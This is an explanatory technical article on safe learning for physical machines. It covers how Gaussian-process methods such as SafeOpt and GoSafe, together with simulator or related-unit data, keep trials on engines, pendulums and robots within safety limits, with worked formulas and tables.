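# Using simulations and other cheap related data to learn safely on real systems

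## Safe learning, simulators and levels of fidelity

Safe learning is a field of machine learning and control engineering that studies programs that learn by trial on a physical system when some trials could damage it. The program, or learner, runs an experiment, records the outcome, updates a statistical model and picks the next experiment, without crossing limits that nobody knows exactly beforehand. Trials on real hardware are slow and risky, so engineers often add data from other sources, such as a simulator or a similar machine that has already been measured. These data can make the real trials fewer and safer, but they can also mislead the learner wherever the simulator or other machine behaves differently from the real system.

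The fuel system of a petrol engine is a typical case. A pump pushes fuel into a high-pressure rail, where the pressure depends mainly on the engine speed and on how much fuel the pump delivers per stroke. To model that dependence, engineers record the pressure at different combinations of speed and pump setting, but some combinations drive it above the permitted maximum. An automatic cut-off will often prevent this, but Schillinger, Ortelt and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safe Active Learning of a High Pressure Fuel Supply System* that even the attempt stresses the engine, wastes test time and may trigger an emergency shutdown. They ran a safe learning method on a car with a 1.4-litre engine. Over two runs, an average of 0.5 measurements per run fell in the forbidden region, always near its edge. After 25 measurements, the model was slightly less accurate than one built from evenly spread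 points (a root mean square error of 0.70 against 0.62), but evenly spread points are chosen without regard to the pressure limit and would be hard to measure on a real car.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) takes a similar approach to tuning controllers. It starts from one set of parameters that keeps a four-rotor drone flying safely, then searches outwards from there.

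### The loop and its two goals

Let x be a setting (here, a speed and a pump stroke), y the output of interest, and z a safety value that must stay at or above a threshold T. The unknown function underlying z is called the safety function. An upper limit can easily be rewritten in this form. Schillinger and colleagues used one minus the ratio of the pressure to its permitted maximum, so a pressure at three quarters of the limit gives 0.25, and the threshold is zero. *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as follows.

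1. An expert supplies a few trials at settings known to be safe, the initial safe set.
2. The learner fits one statistical model to the output and one to each safety function.
3. It goes through a list of candidate settings and keeps those that the models rate as safe with high confidence. These form the safe set.
4. Within the safe set it picks the setting whose trial promises the most information.
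5. It runs that trial on the real system, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

The meaning of "information" in step 4 depends on the purpose, which in safe Bayesian optimisation is to find the best setting. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard algorithm, SafeOpt. Each round, it marks two groups of safe settings: those that could still turn out to be the best, and those at the border of the safe region that could, if a trial went well, certify new settings as safe. It then tries the most uncertain setting across both groups. In tests on random functions, a simpler rule that always takes the most promising safe setting sometimes got stuck, because it passed over mediocre settings near the border even when better ones lay beyond.

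Safe active learning aims instead for an accurate model of the output over the whole safe region, as in the fuel system. Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, chose the next trial with the highest entropy, a measure of unpredictability. For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation σ, the entropy is ½ log(2πeσ²), which grows with σ, so the rule selects the trial where the model is least certain. They derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on an inverted pendulum. The safe set works the same way for both aims, and changing the rule in step 4 turns one method into the other.

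Safe optimisation is stricter than constrained optimisation. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) explains that safe optimisation requires every trial to respect the limits with high probability, while constrained optimisation requires only the final answer to respect them. A constrained method for tuning engines may therefore overheat some of them during the search, as long as the final settings keep an engine cool.

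### Gaussian processes

Nearly all of this work uses a Gaussian process as the model in step 2. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a predicted value and an uncertainty for every untried setting. It assumes that similar settings tend to give similar results. The kernel, k(x, x′), measures how strongly the values at settings x and x′ are related. In common kernels, this number falls as the settings move apart, at a rate set by a parameter called the length-scale. Near a past trial, the prediction is close to that trial's result and the uncertainty is small. Far from all trials, the prediction returns to a default, usually zero after scaling, and the uncertainty returns to its starting value.

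Suppose the learner has made N trials at settings x₁ to x_N. For a new setting x, the predicted safety value μ(x) and its variance σ²(x) are

$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{z}$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2 \mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

Here **z** is the column of N measured safety values, and **k**(x) is the column of N kernel values between the past settings and x (⊤ turns it into a row). **K** is the N-by-N table of kernel values between all pairs of past settings, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and **I** is the identity matrix. k(x, x) is the variance before any data arrive. The standard deviation σ(x), the square root of σ²(x), is the "uncertainty" in the definition above.

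The prediction is a weighted sum of past measurements, with more weight on related settings. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks according to how informative the past trials are about x. The measured values **z** do not appear in the second formula, so with the kernel fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the trials took place. A surprising measurement shifts the prediction without widening the error bars, which are therefore only as reliable as the kernel. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, which begins to matter once a simulator adds thousands of them.

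### The safe set, with numbers

A setting belongs to the safe set if its predicted safety value clears the threshold with room to spare:

$$\mu(x) - \beta^{1/2}\,\sigma(x) \ge T$$

The confidence factor β^(1/2) is the number of standard deviations that the learner subtracts from the prediction before comparing it with the threshold, so a larger factor makes the learner more cautious.

Take an engine with one adjustable setting and a single past trial, which returned a safety value of 1.5 on a scale where the threshold is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 1. Let the noise variance be 0.01 and the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two settings in length-scales. With only one trial the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers, and the formulas become μ = 1.5k/1.01 and σ² = 1 − k²/1.01. Three candidates at growing distance come out like this:

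| Distance d | Kernel value k | Prediction μ | Uncertainty σ | μ − 2σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.42 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | −1.49 |

The nearest candidate is in the safe set with either factor. The middle one passes with a factor of 2 but fails with 3. The farthest one fails with both because its prediction is too uncertain, even though the predicted value is well above the threshold. A trial at 0.6 would reduce the uncertainty around 1.0 and might bring that setting into the safe set. The safe set can grow outwards from the initial trials in this way, but a learner with no other data cannot get past a wide enough unsafe gap.

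The original SafeOpt assumed a known limit on how steeply the safety function can change and used that limit to certify new settings as safe. Sui and colleagues noted that the confidence bound alone also works in practice, and the inequality above uses only that bound.

### What the confidence factor promises

If the model is right, the factor sets a minimum probability of safety. With a factor of 2, each setting in the safe set meets a given threshold with a probability of at least 97.7%, and a factor of 3 raises this to 99.9%. With three independent safety functions the probabilities multiply, so a factor of 2 guarantees only about 93% per trial. The risk of a violation also grows with the number of trials. With one safety function and a factor of 2, if 25 trials all sat exactly on the edge of the safe set and their errors were independent, the chance of no violation would be only 56%.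 Real runs usually do better, because many trials lie well inside the edge.

A mathematical guarantee for a whole run needs more than this. The bounds must hold for all settings and all trials at once, and Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, stress that the standard deviation of a Gaussian process describes one setting at a time. One valid choice of factor that they give is

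$$\beta^{1/2} = B + \frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{K}/\sigma_n^2)}{\delta}}$$

where δ is the failure probability one is willing to accept over the whole run, R bounds the size of the noise in a statistical sense, det is the determinant, and B is an upper limit on the norm of the safety function, a number that grows as the function becomes larger or more jagged than the kernel leads one to expect. In the one-trial example, with B = 2, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the factor comes to 5.9. The learner may then move less than a quarter of a length-scale from its first trial, against about two thirds with a factor of 2. The difference is not always so large: Fiedler and colleagues cite experiments in which a close relative of this bound was often not much wider than the usual rules of thumb. The harder problem is B, which engineers can rarely derive from what they know about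 a machine.

So most practical applications fix the factor at a constant such as 2 or 3, as Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) found in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. They think the result may still be usefully cautious, but agree with Fiedler and colleagues that such shortcuts often void the formal guarantee. Most safe methods also assume that noise has the same spread at every setting and few extreme values. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) say in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* that this assumption fails in many relevant applications.

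The length-scale probably deserves more worry than the factor. If it is too long, the model treats distant settings as similar to those already tried, and the safe set grows larger than the data justify. Schillinger and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated fuel system, averaging over ten runs of 25 measurements each. When they fitted the kernel once, on 5 initial points, an average of 14.7 measurements were unsafe. The average fell to 1.2 with 12 initial points and 0.1 with 20, though by then too few trials remained to explore the rest of the region. Their own method refitted the kernel as data came in and capped the safety model's length-scale at a quarter of the input range for the first 10 points and at half of it up to 20. It averaged 0.8 unsafe measurements and didn't need an expert to mark out a safe region first.

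### Sources, targets and fidelity

Using twelve safe measurements to fit a kernel takes up nearly half the usual budget of 25 for the whole job. Related data that are easier to collect can help. The target is the real system on which the learner must act safely and on which data are scarce. A source is a related system whose data are easy to collect or already on file. Fidelity is how closely a source reproduces the target's behaviour. When the source is a simulator, the sim-to-real gap is the difference between what it predicts and what the real system does. If a simulator predicts a safety value of 0.30 at some setting and the engine returns 0.22, the gap is 0.08, and it is dangerous because the simulator overestimates safety.

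The most familiar source of related data is a physics simulator, which runs fast but may be inaccurate. A simplified model is cruder and needs even less computation. In *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design*, Lau, Srivastava and Bopardikar (2023) use a linear design model of a machine to look for controller gains on the true system, where some gains cause instability. In the process industries, the source may be a pilot plant, a small physical copy of the production line with real chemistry but different heat flow and mixing. The source can also be an earlier unit of the same product. Lau and colleagues give the example of off-the-shelf robot kits, which share one design but perform differently because their parts vary. The source can even be the same unit under other conditions, such as a climate controller that was tuned in summer and now has to work in winter.

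Simulators and earlier real units differ in how much their data show about unsafe operation. A simulated engine can exceed its pressure limit without harm, so simulator data can also cover the unsafe region; Li and colleagues note that such data need not respect the target's safety limits. An earlier real unit had its own limits, so its records will mostly stop short of the boundary the learner needs to locate, however closely they match the target on the safe side.

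A source's fidelity can vary with what it is used to predict. For example, a design model may rank controller gains in nearly the right order but wrongly predict which gains make the system unstable. It would then be useful for finding gains that perform well, but a poor way to check whether they are safe.

### Two routes from source to target

One approach runs the safe learning loop on the real system and uses source data to guide it. The source data can supply the initial safe set, as in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), where experience from earlier antenna-tuning problems provides the safe starting settings for a new one. Source data can also replace the default of zero to which a Gaussian process returns far from its observations. Stenger and colleagues describe a robot whose tuning benefited from predictions learned on a slightly different robot, but only three of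 the 110 hardware papers they reviewed reported a default other than zero or a constant. A third option is to combine source and target data in one joint model that also estimates how the two are related.

The other route, called zero-shot transfer, is to do all the learning in simulation and then run the finished policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, on the real machine. Engineers take this route when the policy is a large neural network. According to Stenger and colleagues, training such a network by deep reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and reward, typically takes millions of interactions. No real robot could safely provide that many. Tuning a conventional controller usually involves fewer than ten parameters, and tens of experiments may be enough. But a tuned controller can never do better than its fixed structure allows, and neural networks have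 surpassed classical control on some complex tasks, such as using camera images to pick up objects.

When the sim-to-real gap does the most harm depends on how the simulator is used. If a safe learning loop combines simulated data with real trials, each real trial corrects the model a little. An inaccurate simulator therefore does the most harm early, when simulated data far outnumber real measurements and the safe set is estimated largely from the simulated data. A policy trained wholly in simulation gets no such correction before its first real run. Any protection must come from the training itself, for example from randomly varying the simulator's physics so that the policy does not depend on one version of them, or from separate safeguards on the machine. The two approaches can also be combined, with a simulator supplying the starting parameters and a safe learning loop adjusting them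 on the hardware.

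## Why learning from a cheap copy first can be safer

Source data could make real trials safer for four reasons. Failures in a simulator don't damage the real system. A learner that starts with more information may need fewer real trials. It can use the source data to fit its statistical model before the first risky trial. It can also find safe settings that a learner with only target data would never reach. Each reason can hold without the others, and some have stronger evidence than others.

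### Failures that break nothing

Measurements from both sides of a safety limit locate it best, but on real hardware every measurement from the unsafe side is a failure. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) counted such failures in *GoSafe*, using a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a motor-driven arm. A controller must keep moving the arm to hold the pole upright. They tuned two of the controller's settings with a constrained optimisation method that was allowed to break the limits during its search. In two runs, the method found its best settings after 28 and 18 trials, with 10 and 7 failures along the way. In a simulator, the same search would have used only computing time, and every failure would have helped to map the unsafe region.

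However, a map of unsafe settings learned in a simulator would show which settings are unsafe in the simulator, and these may differ from the ones that are unsafe on the real system. For example, a simulated pendulum that leaves out the real motor's delays may stay upright with settings that would topple the real one.

Many sources also contain no failures. Li and colleagues tested their method on records from two related engines, using one as the source and the other as the target. They kept only source records that stayed within the target's upper temperature limit, so the source data contained no examples of overheating.

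### Fewer real trials

Every trial risks harm and also wears the machine, as Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) note in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. With a confidence factor of 2 and every trial on the edge of the safe set, using source data to cut a run from 25 trials to 10 raises the chance of no violation from 56% to 79%. This assumes that the source data leave the risk of each trial unchanged. If they raise it from 2.3% to 5.6%, 10 trials are as likely to cause a violation as the original 25.

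Li and colleagues counted how many of the chosen trials were unsafe. The first four benchmarks below are mathematical test functions and the last uses the engine records, so no machine was at risk. If the model fits well, at most about 2.3% of trials should be unsafe.

| Benchmark | Trials per run | Unsafe, no source data | Unsafe, source and target modelled together | Unsafe, model parameters learned from the source and frozen |
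|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random functions, one setting | 50 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Random functions, two settings | 100 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| Branin function | 100 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Hartmann function | 100 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Engine records | 200 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 23.5% |

Modelling source and target together lowered the share of unsafe trials in two benchmarks and raised it in three. On the engine records, the learner with source data would cause fewer violations in total only if it finished in under 72% of the trials that the learner without source data needed. It mapped the safe region in significantly fewer trials, but it learned the engine's emissions only about as well as the other learner. Source data therefore reduces total violations on the engine only if engineers stop early, and how early they can stop depends on what they want to learn.

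### Fitting the model in advance

A Gaussian process needs a length-scale and other parameters before it can produce a safe set. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the safety requirements hold from the start, so these parameters can't first be tuned on the target. Without a source, an expert has to set them by hand or fit them to the few initial points, and fitting them worked badly on the simulated fuel system. Source data can be used to tune them instead. In their benchmarks, Li and colleagues had 100 to 500 source points and 10 to 20 initial points from the target.

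The last column of the table shows how this can fail. Its method, published by Rothfuss and colleagues in 2022, learns the model's parameters from source data and then keeps them fixed. On the engine records, almost a quarter of its trials were unsafe, five times the share for a learner that had no source data but refitted its model as target data came in. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this method, since such methods normally learn from several sources and here it had only one. The joint model in the previous column fixes only the parameters that describe the source and keeps fitting those that describe how the target differs from it.

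A formal guarantee also needs a number B that limits how large and jagged the safety function can be. Fiedler and colleagues found that too small a value easily leads to safety violations, while setting B very high to be cautious can leave the learner stuck at its starting point. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents an algorithm that estimates B from data, with a proof of safety that relies on its own assumptions.

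Fiedler and colleagues avoid using B. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies settings as safe using only the steepest possible slope of the safety function and the largest possible measurement error. The confidence factor still affects where the learner explores, but it no longer affects safety. They suggest deriving the slope from physical knowledge or an accurate simulator. This requires less of a simulator than predicting safety values, because a simulator that puts every temperature ten degrees too low can still have the right slopes. So far, the evidence for LoSBO comes from numerical experiments.

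### Safe regions out of reach

Baumann and colleagues note that even linear systems can have several separate safe regions, and a learner that starts in one may miss a better controller in another. Li and colleagues proved a limit on how far a learner can reach with target data alone.

Their theorem concerns a Gaussian process with a default prediction of zero and N past trials. The safety values are scaled so that their squares sum to at most N, which is true of data with unit variance. Let σₙ² be the noise variance and s² the prior variance of the safety function, at most 1. The kernel must weaken with distance: for every small number ε there is a distance r beyond which the kernel value never exceeds ε. Choose an ε smaller than sσₙ/√N. For any setting x at least r away from all past trials, the probability that its safety value q(x) meets the threshold T is then limited by

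$$P\big(q(x)\ge T\big)\;\le\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{N\varepsilon/\sigma_n^2-T}{\sqrt{s^2-N\varepsilon^2/\sigma_n^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than a standard deviations above its mean. Φ(2), for example, is 97.7%.

The proof starts from the formulas for the prediction μ(x) and the variance σ²(x). In both, the distance to past trials matters only through the column **k**(x). Each of its N entries is at most ε, so its length as a vector is at most √N·ε. The matrix **K** + σₙ²**I** has no eigenvalue below σₙ², so its inverse stretches a vector by a factor of at most 1/σₙ². The column of measured values has a length of at most √N. Multiplying the three limits shows that the prediction cannot exceed Nε/σₙ². In the same way, past trials can reduce the variance by at most Nε²/σₙ². The bound combines the highest possible prediction with the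 lowest possible uncertainty. (If the numerator is negative, that last step does not work, but then the prediction lies below the threshold and the probability of safety is under one half.)

Li and colleagues illustrate the theorem with one adjustable setting, 10 past trials, a noise variance of 0.01, a prior variance of 1 and a threshold of 0. The confidence factor is 2, so a setting must have a probability of at least Φ(2), or about 97.7%, of being safe.

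- With ε = 0.002, the numerator is 10 × 0.002 / 0.01 = 2.
- The denominator is √(1 − 0.004), or about 0.998, so the bound is almost exactly Φ(2).
- Their kernel, a common type named Matérn-5/2, falls to 0.002 at a distance of 4.485 length-scales.
- The fitted length-scale is 0.1256, which puts the limit of the learner's reach at 4.485 × 0.1256, or about 0.563.

They put the second safe region more than 0.7 away, so the learner cannot get there.

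More trials in the first region extend the limit only slowly. With 100 trials and the same kernel, the limit is about 0.72, which would no longer strictly rule out reaching a region 0.7 away. But the theorem describes a worst case, and the actual reach is much shorter. For example, after a single trial with a safety value of 1, the theorem's limit is 3.2 length-scales, while the exact formulas give a reach of 0.37. In the demonstration by Li and colleagues, the safe set hardly grew as the learner added trials.

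The result holds for any rule for picking trials, so it covers both safe active learning and safe optimisation. However, it depends on the kernel. With the usual kernels, the correlation between two settings weakens as they get further apart, but with a cosine kernel it repeats indefinitely, so a trial can be informative about settings arbitrarily far away.

The confidence factor needed to limit the learner's reach also depends on the safety threshold, T. If T is zero or higher, any positive factor is enough. If T is negative, the factor must be larger than |T|/s, where s is the prior standard deviation. Otherwise, every untested setting counts as safe by default. For example, with a threshold of −2.5, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a factor of 2, the lower bound at an untested setting is −2, which is above the threshold, so the setting counts as safe.

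Source data can get around this limit because some of the data may lie inside the second region. A joint model relates the source data to the target, so settings in that region are no longer far from all data. When Li and colleagues added a source to their example, the model predicted with high confidence that much of the second region was safe. In their benchmarks, learners with source data entered regions that the learner without it rarely or never found. However, they kept a benchmark problem only if the target had at least two separate safe regions and each overlapped with a safe region of the source. The results show that a well-matched source can open up a separate region, but they don't show how often real sources match that well.

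### Stopping a trial in time

GoSafe, an algorithm by Baumann and colleagues, reaches separate regions without relying on a source for each one. SafeOpt treats a trial as a single event in which the learner picks a controller setting and waits for the result. But a pole takes time to fall, and a program that monitors the trial can switch controllers before it does. GoSafe uses this time and works in three stages.

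1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state until it has explored the safe region around the first setting.
2. It varies the starting state as well, always within what it has certified as safe, to learn which controller settings can recover the machine from which states.
3. It tries settings from anywhere, including some that may be unsafe, and monitors the machine's state. When the state nears the border of the recoverable states, it switches to a backup controller that can recover from there.

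If a third-stage trial finishes without a switch, the algorithm has found a new safe setting, and SafeOpt then explores around it. A trial that the algorithm stopped might have gone well if it had continued, so the algorithm can try that setting again once the set of recoverable states has grown.

On the Furuta pendulum, the first stage took 20 trials and the second another 100. The algorithm cut short most of the third-stage trials, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several runs of the whole procedure. Well over a hundred additional trials is a lot for a slight improvement, and might not be worthwhile on a machine that wears quickly.

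GoSafe needs a process that unfolds over time and a state that the program can measure often enough; on the pendulum it took 50 readings a second. The method offers no protection if a machine can cross its safety limit faster than the sensors and the backup can respond. It also needs one safe starting controller. Baumann and colleagues say this can often come from a simulation, so the method may still use a copy of the machine. The proof of safety requires the same kind of limit B as SafeOpt, and limits on how steeply the safety function changes. The pendulum experiment used a fixed factor of 3 instead of the one from the proof. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best controller only if that controller never drives the machine to the border of the recoverable states.

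*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) extended GoSafe to systems with many state variables and tested it in simulation and on a robot arm. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) covers two algorithms, SAILR and SOOPER, that treat a trial as over whenever the backup policy has to step in. It also notes that safe Bayesian optimisation has succeeded on real systems but is limited to a few parameters.

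### Shallow dips and true gaps

*Safe global optimization of expensive noisy black-box functions in the δ-Lipschitz framework* (Sergeyev, Candelieri and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for systems with a single adjustable setting. Like LoSBO, the method must be given the steepest possible slope and the largest possible measurement error. From each safe measurement, it moves as far as these limits allow. If the slope is at most 4, the error at most 0.1 and the threshold 0, a reading of 1.0 allows a step of (1.0 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2. A reading of 0.25 allows a step of only 0.0125, and a reading of 0.2 or less allows none. When no step is allowed, the method repeats the measurement, up to 15 times in the paper's experiments, because a new reading may be high enough for another small step.

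In this way it can move gradually through a dip where the safety value stays just above the threshold. It cannot cross even a small gap where the value falls below the threshold, although Li and colleagues describe it as a method for such gaps. Sergeyev and colleagues write that there is "no way to go through unsafe zones" without a safe starting point on the other side. Mapping the safe region also took between 41 and 1,002 measurements on 18 test functions, while the fuel system was limited to 25 in total.

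### Where the risk goes

The main objection is that using source data still carries risk, because it assumes that the source and target are related, and engineers can check this only in part. Inside the first safe region, they can compare the two trial by trial. In a separate region they have no target data, so the first trial there depends on the source data and on the assumption that the relation seen in the first region still holds.

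The example by Li and colleagues shows how learning can go wrong even with a good source. The target's safety function is sin(10x³ − 5x − 10) + x²/3 − 1/2, and the source has sin(x²) in place of x²/3. At x = 0.5, well inside the second region, the source's value is 0.72 and the target's is 0.55, so both are safe. At x = 0.75, just past the region's far edge, the source's value is still 0.14, but the target's is −0.21. A learner that assumed the target had the same safety boundary as the source would run an unsafe trial there. The joint model's uncertainty should prevent this, as long as the learner has not overestimated the task correlation, which measures how closely the source and target rise and fall together.

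A learner without a source also depends on assumptions it cannot fully check. SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if the model and B are right, according to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023). Fiedler and colleagues note that no algorithm can solve the problem without assumptions, and they argue that safety should rest only on those that practitioners can interpret and consider reliable. By that standard, a source may even have an advantage. An engineer can list the effects that a simulator leaves out, or the parts that changed between two units, and judge whether they matter near the limit, while hardly anyone could make a similar judgment about B.

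This reply is convincing when engineers understand the source well, but much less so when they chose it because its data was already available. If the source and target turn out to be unrelated, some joint models can fall back on target data alone, according to Li and colleagues, while others will fit badly. But even with a model that can fall back, detecting the mismatch requires target data, and in a separate region the first such data come from the trial that might cause damage. It makes sense to have an emergency stop or a backup controller ready for that trial if the machine allows one.

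## Choosing the related data and modelling it together with real data

The risk of such a trial depends on the source data and on the model that links them to the target. Engineers first have to check that the two systems are comparable, then decide how much source data to collect and where, and finally choose a joint model.

### Matching inputs and safety limits

A joint model compares the two systems setting by setting, so each input must represent the same quantity on both. In the engine data that Li and colleagues used, the source engine had five inputs (speed, load, air-fuel ratio, ignition angle and fuel cut-off), but the target's records had only the first four. They dropped the fuel cut-off, which they considered irrelevant. Because an engine responds with a delay, they also added past values of the inputs, which brought the total to 13.

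In another benchmark, they compared one prototype engine under two sets of conditions. They wanted to vary only the speed and air charge, but the other two inputs, camshaft position and air-fuel ratio, also fluctuated in the records. They therefore fitted a model to all the data and used its predictions with these two inputs held constant. This made the inputs match, but the learner was then exploring a model of the engine instead of actual measurements.

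Small mismatches can matter too. If the ignition angle on one engine is slightly off, the resulting error in the safety value is roughly the offset times the slope of the safety function. If the safety value drops steeply near the limit, the error is largest there, where the learner most needs accuracy. When the source and target have different inputs that matter, engineers need a model that can translate between them. One option is a deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into another. *Multi-fidelity modeling with different input domain definitions using Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) uses this method for differing inputs.

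The safety quantities of the source and target also have to correspond. When one system has fewer limits than the other, Li and colleagues give it placeholder limits that every setting meets. These placeholders add no information, so if nobody recorded the oil pressure on the earlier unit, the learner has to model the target's oil pressure from target data alone.

Engineers also need to decide whether a limit applies to the true value or to the sensor reading. If the reading can trigger an emergency stop, the learner should include the measurement noise σₙ in its uncertainty, which changes from σ to √(σ² + σₙ²). This raises the uncertainty most where the model is confident. For example, with noise of 0.1, an uncertainty of 0.05 rises to 0.11.

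### Where to sample the source

Lau and colleagues evaluate their design model at every candidate controller setting, including those that would make the real machine unstable, because simulated failures do no harm. They use the setting that performs best in the design model as the first real trial and as the only setting in the initial safe set. Their proof of safety assumes that this setting is safe on the real machine, which the design model alone cannot guarantee.

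Records from an earlier unit are most informative if that unit had a looser safety limit than the target, as a development prototype might. Otherwise, the joint model has to extrapolate to the boundary from safe data on both systems.

It also helps to have source and target data at the same settings. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (Le Gratiet, 2012) describes the usual arrangement, in which the settings of the slow, accurate runs are a subset of those of the fast runs. This isn't necessary, but it makes the model's parameters easier to estimate, because each pair of results shows directly how the two systems differ. Engineers can arrange this with a simulator by simulating the setting of each real trial, but they can't choose the settings in old records. *Transfer Learning with Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Tighineanu, Reiss and colleagues,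 2021) notes that methods built around such subsets do not suit generic historical data.

### How many points and how many sources

In an appendix, Li and colleagues varied the amount of source data for the two-input Branin function. They created the sources by randomly changing the function's constants. More source data led to a more accurate model and a larger safe set, but the gains levelled off at around 100 points. Every joint model beat the learner without source data, partly because the test covered safe regions that this learner never reached.

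The figure of 100 probably won't apply to systems with more inputs or more jagged functions. The experiments on the two engines used 500 source points out of hundreds of thousands. Earlier work on the same records had found little improvement beyond a few thousand random points, or a few hundred well-chosen ones.

They also compared one, three and four sources, with 20 or 30 points from each. Three sources did significantly better than one, and ten more points per source seemed to help more than a fourth source. The total amount of data may explain part of both results, because the comparisons did not keep it constant. At 20 points each, three sources supply 60 points and one source supplies 20. Three sources with 30 points each supply 90, while four sources with 20 each supply 80.

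Each additional source also adds parameters to the model. In a test with five sources, Tighineanu and colleagues had to fit 18 to 33 parameters at once, depending on the joint model. Methods that fitted the sources one after another, with at most three parameters at a time, did better. With a single source and few source points, however, fitting everything together worked best, because a model fitted only to the sparse source data was poor. With plentiful source data, all the methods performed about equally well. These tests involved optimisation without safety limits, so they show which models predict well enough to find good settings, but not which ones keep trials safe.

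### From a source reading to a safe setting

The value of a source reading depends mainly on the task correlation ρ. Suppose the safety values of source and target both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the threshold is 0. A simulator returns exactly 1.5 at some setting, without noise, and there are no other data. The standard formula for two correlated normal quantities then gives a prediction of 1.5ρ for the target, with a variance of 1 − ρ². With a confidence factor of 2, the lower bound is

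$$1.5\rho - 2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

| Correlation ρ | Prediction | Uncertainty | Lower bound | Smallest source reading that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | −0.98 | 3.46 |

With a correlation of 0.95, the setting is well inside the safe set. At 0.8 it is exactly on the edge, and at 0.5 it is well outside. The last column gives the lowest simulator reading at which the setting would qualify. At a correlation of 0.5, fewer than one setting in 3,000 would reach that reading. A source with that correlation can make predictions slightly more accurate, but it is almost never enough to certify a setting without target data.

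The learner has to estimate ρ from data and may overestimate it. In this calculation, if it assumes that ρ is 0.95 when the true value is 0.5, it will accept this setting even though the setting has about a 19% chance of being unsafe.

### The autoregressive model

A joint model extends this calculation from one setting to all of them. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, proposed one for combining a few runs of a detailed computer program with many runs of a simpler one. Their example used two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In this autoregressive model, the target equals the source times a scale factor a, plus a residual:

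$$f_t(x) = a\,f_s(x) + r(x)$$

Here f_s is the source function, f_t is the target function and r is the residual. The source and the residual each get their own Gaussian process, with kernels k_s and k_r, and the model assumes that they are independent. The covariances, which play the part of kernel values between any two measurements, follow from the formula:

- Between two source measurements, the covariance is k_s(x, x′).
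- Between a source and a target measurement, it is a·k_s(x, x′).
- Between two target measurements, it is a²·k_s(x, x′) + k_r(x, x′).

With these covariances in place of the ordinary kernel values, the usual formulas for the prediction and the uncertainty still apply. If the source has standard deviation s_s and the residual s_r, the correlation at any one setting is

$$\rho = \frac{a\,s_s}{\sqrt{a^2 s_s^2 + s_r^2}}$$

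The scale factor and the correlation are therefore different. A target that is always half the source has a scale factor of 0.5 but a correlation of 1. They are equal only if the source and target have the same variance, as in the example above.

Le Gratiet states another assumption, that once the source's value at a setting is known exactly, its values at other settings add no information about the target at that setting. The assumption would fail if, for instance, the real system behaved like the simulator but with every setting slightly shifted.

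The model can use a single target trial to correct the source over a whole neighbourhood. Take a scale factor of 0.8 and a residual variance of 0.36, which gives a correlation of 0.8, and suppose the simulator is noiseless and has covered every setting. At one setting it returns 1.5, so the model predicts 1.2 for the target. A noiseless real trial returns 1.1, so the residual there is −0.1. At a second setting, 0.6 length-scales away, the simulator returns 1.0. With the same kernel as in the earlier examples, the second setting has these lower bounds:

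- From the simulator alone, the bound is 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.40.
- From the real trial alone, it is 0.92 − 2 × 0.55 = −0.18.
- From both together, it is 0.72 − 2 × 0.33 = 0.06.

The setting can be certified using the source and target data together, but not using either alone. Doubling the residual's length-scale would raise the bound to 0.35, because the correction measured at the first setting would apply more reliably at the second. A simulator with a large but smooth error can therefore be more useful than one with smaller errors that vary abruptly.

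The uncertainty in this model has two parts. If the source runs cover the settings of the target runs and all runs are noiseless, as in Le Gratiet, the variance of the target's prediction is a² times the variance of the source's prediction, plus the remaining variance of the residual. Engineers can see from this whether they need more simulations or more real trials. In the example above, more simulations would not help, since the residual accounts for all the uncertainty. Lau and colleagues similarly prove that, with noiseless source data at every setting of the real trials, the most the learner can learn from those trials depends only on the residual and the measurement noise.

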